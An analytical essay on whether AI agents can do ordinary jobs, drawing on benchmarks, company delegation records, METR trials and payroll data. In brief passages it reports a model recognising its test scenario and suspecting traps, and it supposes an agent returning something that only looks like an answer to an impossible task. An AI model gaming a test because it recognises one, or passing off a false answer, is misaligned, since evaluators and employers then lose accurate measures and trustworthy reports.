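A simulation can also mislead in the other direction if the agent recognises it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It remembered details from the research paper about the test, such as how the simulator calculates demand, and it suspected a trap when a supplier closed or a customer complained. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs does make some suppliers dishonest. Still, its low score may not predict well how it would run a real machine.

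*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs moved from simulation to real businesses in late November. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, websites and advertising budgets. They couldn't contact potential customers uninvited, and they had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

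All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money in the 77 hours they ran. The table shows the totals of their individual figures.

| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every entrant, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill. Fable 5.2 lost more than twice as much but found 11 customers, which many investors would consider a better start. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, and Andon Labs ran no human businesses for comparison. A test lasting several months would be much more informative.

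Using real money and real customers adds a difficulty that the simulated year can't. Simulated customers buy according to a formula based on things like price, season and weather, whereas real customers may never notice that a business exists. The agent has to work out whether the problem is the product, the price or the advertising.

### Whether the tests are too self-contained

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham argued that even perfect scores on the RLI, APEX-Agents and GDPval wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions. Each test gives the agent a single written request and grades what it sends back. Ordinary work involves going back and forth to find out what somebody wants, and it takes place inside a company with its own policies and plans. They expected agents with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time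 producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

When the argument was made, the best scores were about 4% on the RLI, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. All three have risen since, the first two by a great deal. The argument was about the work the tests leave out, so the gains don't refute it. They make it more important, because a company that sees a score of 82% may be tempted to treat the agent as a replacement for an analyst.

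A fairer test of the argument is whether models with high scores also do well on work that nobody has prepared for them. The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in Hong's test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This supports Brand and Burnham, although Epoch is a single employer and probably expects more of its researchers than a typical office expects of its median worker.

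The argument looks weaker when the missing context is written down. The September version of APEX-Agents required agents to search old messages for the firm's preferences, and the best score still went above 80%. Brand and Burnham were also right to suspect that poor scaffolds were lowering scores, so some of the gap between the models' work and a finished project came from the scaffolds rather than a lack of ability.

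They mainly treat the lack of conversation as making the tests unrealistically easy, but it can also make them unrealistically hard. A freelancer who isn't sure what a client wants can send a rough draft and ask, whereas an RLI agent gets one chance to deliver and is told not to ask questions. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did better work when a critic sent it back with complaints, and a real client's complaints would be better informed. If evaluators let a client return the work once with comments, the automation rate might well rise.

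## Checking the claim against workplace records

Benchmarks consist of tasks prepared in advance. AI companies also have records of what happens when their own staff give AI ordinary work, and OpenAI and Google published some of these records in the autumn of 2026. They cover the vague requests and broken tools that benchmarks mostly leave out, but they are harder to interpret because the staff chose the tasks and the companies scored the results.

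### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents working without human help finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that the estimate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same months.

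Success varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring suits a tireless worker because a fault can appear after hours of normal operation, by which time a person on the night shift may have stopped looking. Serving code has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing. A manager who knew only the average success rate might delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the serving code.

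For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the attempt had succeeded. The company updated the method for the November comparison, but the time bands still come from estimates of human effort, and an AI judge may pass too many attempts. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects passed more than twice as many projects as human evaluators did.

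The September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier finds a clear outcome for 70 of 100 tasks and counts 32 of them as successes. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. It's probably nearer the low end if most of the unclear tasks require judgement, since agents tend to do worse on those.

Researchers also decide which tasks to delegate, and their choices can change the success rate even if the agent stays the same. Imagine an agent that succeeds at half of all debugging tasks and a tenth of all design tasks. If debugging makes up a third of what researchers delegate and design the rest, the agent succeeds about 23% of the time. If researchers learn from experience and raise debugging to nine-tenths, the success rate rises to 46%.

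The bias can also go the other way. The September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. A researcher who trusts an agent with harder work will see more failures than one who keeps giving it the same easy jobs. OpenAI accepts that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. To isolate them, it could set aside a fixed sample of real tasks from March and give them to each new model.

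### How far the records fall short of the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's records and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with those predicted from benchmark scores. For most of the predictions, he took a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general measure of AI ability, and converted it into the time horizon METR would be expected to find. He also used *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development.

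| Prediction of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI trend for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row is based on a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An employee who wants an agent to succeed four times out of five can therefore give it only jobs that a person would finish in about ten minutes.

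OpenAI's own figures roughly support the twelve-minute estimate, though it sounds implausibly short for an agent that finishes nearly half of all three-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October success rates, and treating the bands as three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The gap between the horizons is wide because doubling the length of a task lowered success only from 46% to 35% in OpenAI's records. If success also falls slowly with length among short tasks, agents fail a fair number of those too.

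Naam discusses three objections to his comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The objection about the ECI counts against the largest ratios. The converted figure of 26.7 hours is for 80% success, but METR's longest published horizon, 27 hours, is for 50%. Converting METR's figure to 80% success gives between 4.8 and 8.7 hours, depending on the curve. That is 24 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a ratio of 33 is believable and a ratio of 133 probably isn't. The ratio is smaller at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is only about 11 times the 2.4 hours implied by OpenAI's records.

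Impossible tasks could account for part of what is left. A researcher might, for example, ask for an analysis of deleted data. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. OpenAI's agents would then have succeeded at about 58% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 44% in the longer one. On those tasks, the 80% horizon would be about 46 minutes instead of 17, and a similar correction would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. But an employer can't ignore impossible tasks altogether, because an agent might work all night on one and return something that looks like an answer, whereas a good colleague would report within the hour that the data were missing.

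Of these questions, whether Anthropic is far ahead is the hardest to settle because the company has published less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

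Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers' labour. AI progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If better methods alone caused the doubling, she estimates they must be improving two to three times as fast. But developing better methods also takes computing power for experiments. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

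Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic's agents can't necessarily be left alone with long tasks. Someone who runs many agents, quickly discards bad results and builds on the good ones could get far more done even if each agent failed half the time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

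The best public evidence against a decisive lead is Hong's test of six models on Epoch AI's own work, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also fell short of the standard for an employee. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. But a weaker form of Naam's main point still holds for the models that other companies can buy: an employer should expect a workplace horizon perhaps a tenth as long as the published one, and possibly shorter at high success rates.

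His argument that real-world progress is much slower than forecast is less convincing. He compares 80% horizons between June and October. But if METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, its usual curve would predict a rise from a 23% success rate in March to 49% by October, and from 13% to 32%. OpenAI reported 46% and 35%, though changes in what researchers delegated may have produced some of that rise. The records show agents starting from a much lower level at work than on METR's benchmark, but they don't show slower improvement over those seven months.

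### Running hours and supervision hours

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long the agents ran. eWeek converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, a total that adds together agents running at the same time, including helpers launched by other agents. The figure has caused more confusion than the company's success rates. Fortune (2026), for example, described it as "more than three days of research output" for each day the human researchers worked.

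Running time can also understate what agents accomplish. When they succeed, they are often several times faster than people, so an hour of running might replace an afternoon of human work. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the number of agent-workdays would halve even though OpenAI was getting just as much done. The amount of work an hour represents changes with every release for an agent, while it stays fairly stable for a human employee.

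By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Spending also rose, with the median researcher's use worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $552,000 over 230 working days. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models, EconoTimes reports. Both figures measure inputs to the research and don't show what it produced.

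Supervision time would be more useful to an employer. At 5.7 agent-workdays, each researcher has about 46 hours of agent work to track every day. If each hour needed five minutes of reading and correction, supervision would take 3.8 hours, nearly half the working day. At 11 minutes, it would take the whole day. So either the agents need very little attention for most of the time they run, or people are checking less than they should.

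There are signs of both. An agent waiting for an experiment to finish needs no attention. But researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", a common name for careless machine-made work. Checking can also lag behind production. In October, the company released a batch of AI-written mathematical results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

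Counting interventions, as OpenAI did in September, doesn't show how much supervision agents need, because a five-word reminder and an hour of joint debugging each count as one. The building firm could learn more by recording how many minutes its bookkeeper spends on each task after delegating it, including time spent explaining what is wanted and recovering from the interruption. If a task used to take the bookkeeper an hour and now takes 20 minutes of explaining and checking, the agent has saved 40 minutes, however long it ran.

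OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without them (1 ÷ 0.6), far below the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The two groups used different models and answered different questions, and neither answer came from measured output. People who like working with agents may also be poor judges of how much time they save.

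### From code to finished software

Counts of code and experiments come closer to measuring output. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster, and that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not explain all of the increase. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

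A count of code changes can also mislead, since a developer can double it by splitting each large change into two small ones. Even if the changes are as large and as good as before, more changes mean more mistakes. If three in every 100 changes go wrong, a team that moves from 100 changes a month to 200 has six to undo instead of three. The team also spends twice as long on review, unless it reviews each change faster.

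Much faster coding can lead to a far smaller increase in finished software. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, of which 36 were coding. Coding at 2.8 times the old speed cuts those 36 hours to 13, so the release takes 77 hours and the team can finish 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the gain to 56%. This example is simpler than the work of real teams, and some of the extra code may go into larger releases or programs nobody needs. But the same arithmetic applies to the bookkeeper, because an agent that posts entries instantly won't close the quarter much sooner if most of the delay comes from waiting for subcontractors' invoices.

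Customers also have to want the extra software. If every firm can release 30% more apps and customers have no more time to use them, each release is worth less. A coworker's productivity at a single firm can therefore rise more than the industry's useful output does.

### METR's trials of people working with AI

None of these output figures shows what the same people would have done without AI, but a randomised trial can. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

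People still cite the result as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but the tools tested are now well over a year old. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. Tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

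By then, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, which was a more serious problem for the trial than small numbers. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower pay may also explain some of the reluctance. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

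Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. If the developer submits only the eight to a trial, the measured saving will be 5%. Across all ten tasks, the saving is 22%.

Agents also made working time harder to define. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they reported for a task might include time on another one. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit for these developers, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable. The trial failed because developers refused to give up the AI it was testing. Their refusal is weak evidence of how much time AI saves, since people can like a tool that doesn't save any, but it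 suggests that these professionals found the agents useful enough to keep.

METR changed the design for its November 2026 pilot. Everyone worked on the same task, which was to speed up a training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, the time fell from eight hours to about 4.4, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design avoids the problem of developers holding back tasks. It also counts active human time instead of the agents' running time, so it measures how much human attention a given result takes, which is close to what an employer wants to know. But it can't measure the total benefit of AI, because nobody worked without it. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a fifth, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast.

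The task was also favourable because a program's running time is easy to measure, so both the person and the agent can tell at once whether a change has helped. A similar trial with bookkeepers would need several sets of accounts with known errors, and would have to count the errors left at the end as well as the hours. Until someone runs trials like that, the speed-up of 1.8 is best treated as the gain from one model to a later one on a single well-suited task.

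### Jobs at the start of careers

If any firm could now hire AI as a median coworker, employment should fall, or at least grow more slowly, in the occupations most exposed to it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tests this with US payroll data. The Lab follows 25,000 firms that use ADP for payroll. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The Lab ranks more than 730 occupations by Eloundou's exposure scores and compares how employment in them has changed since that month.

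| Workers | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

At those rates, the most exposed occupations would have had about 12% fewer young workers in April 2026 than in November 2022, and the least exposed about 7% more. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell substantially, while the number of young home health aides grew. The youngest group made up only 7.4% of workers at the start, which helps explain why the difference across all ages is so modest.

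The pattern fits what METR found about context. A new graduate and an agent both arrive knowing little about the firm, so an employer can more easily replace the graduate with an agent than replace someone who has kept the books for ten years. Employment also fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but there was no such link where people mostly work on tasks with it.

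The timing fits less well, because AI could do very little of a junior employee's job without help in late 2022 and 2023. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched or beat experts in only an eighth of its GDPval comparisons. Substitution by AI is therefore a weak explanation for any early decline, though some firms may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. It better explains the recent part of the decline, which the Lab reports has deepened.

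Other researchers disagree about the cause, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether they encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose work the Stanford lab builds on, say the pattern remains after they account for remote work and interest rates. Yale's Budget Lab finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

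The choice of firms limits the Stanford figures too. They cover only firms that stayed in the sample for all five years, which leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. They therefore miss new companies that never hire juniors because agents do their work, as well as new companies that hire many juniors because agents make them more productive. Payroll data also can't show whether a customer service job that disappeared went to an agent or to a worker in another country.

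Comparisons between firms are better evidence of substitution than national totals because they can show whether jobs disappear where AI arrives. They would be more useful still if they recorded which tasks the AI took over and who did them before. Another check is total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If firms had in effect added millions of capable workers, it should have started to grow faster. As of May 2026, the Lab saw no break from the recent growth of total factor productivity in the United States, although such figures would be slow to reflect the models released later that year.

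Employment data are least useful for detecting jobs that were never created. Suppose the building firm takes on 30% more work and its bookkeeper copes by using an agent. The payroll still shows one bookkeeper, even if the firm would otherwise have hired a second. It would also show one if the bookkeeper had handled the extra work by working longer hours.
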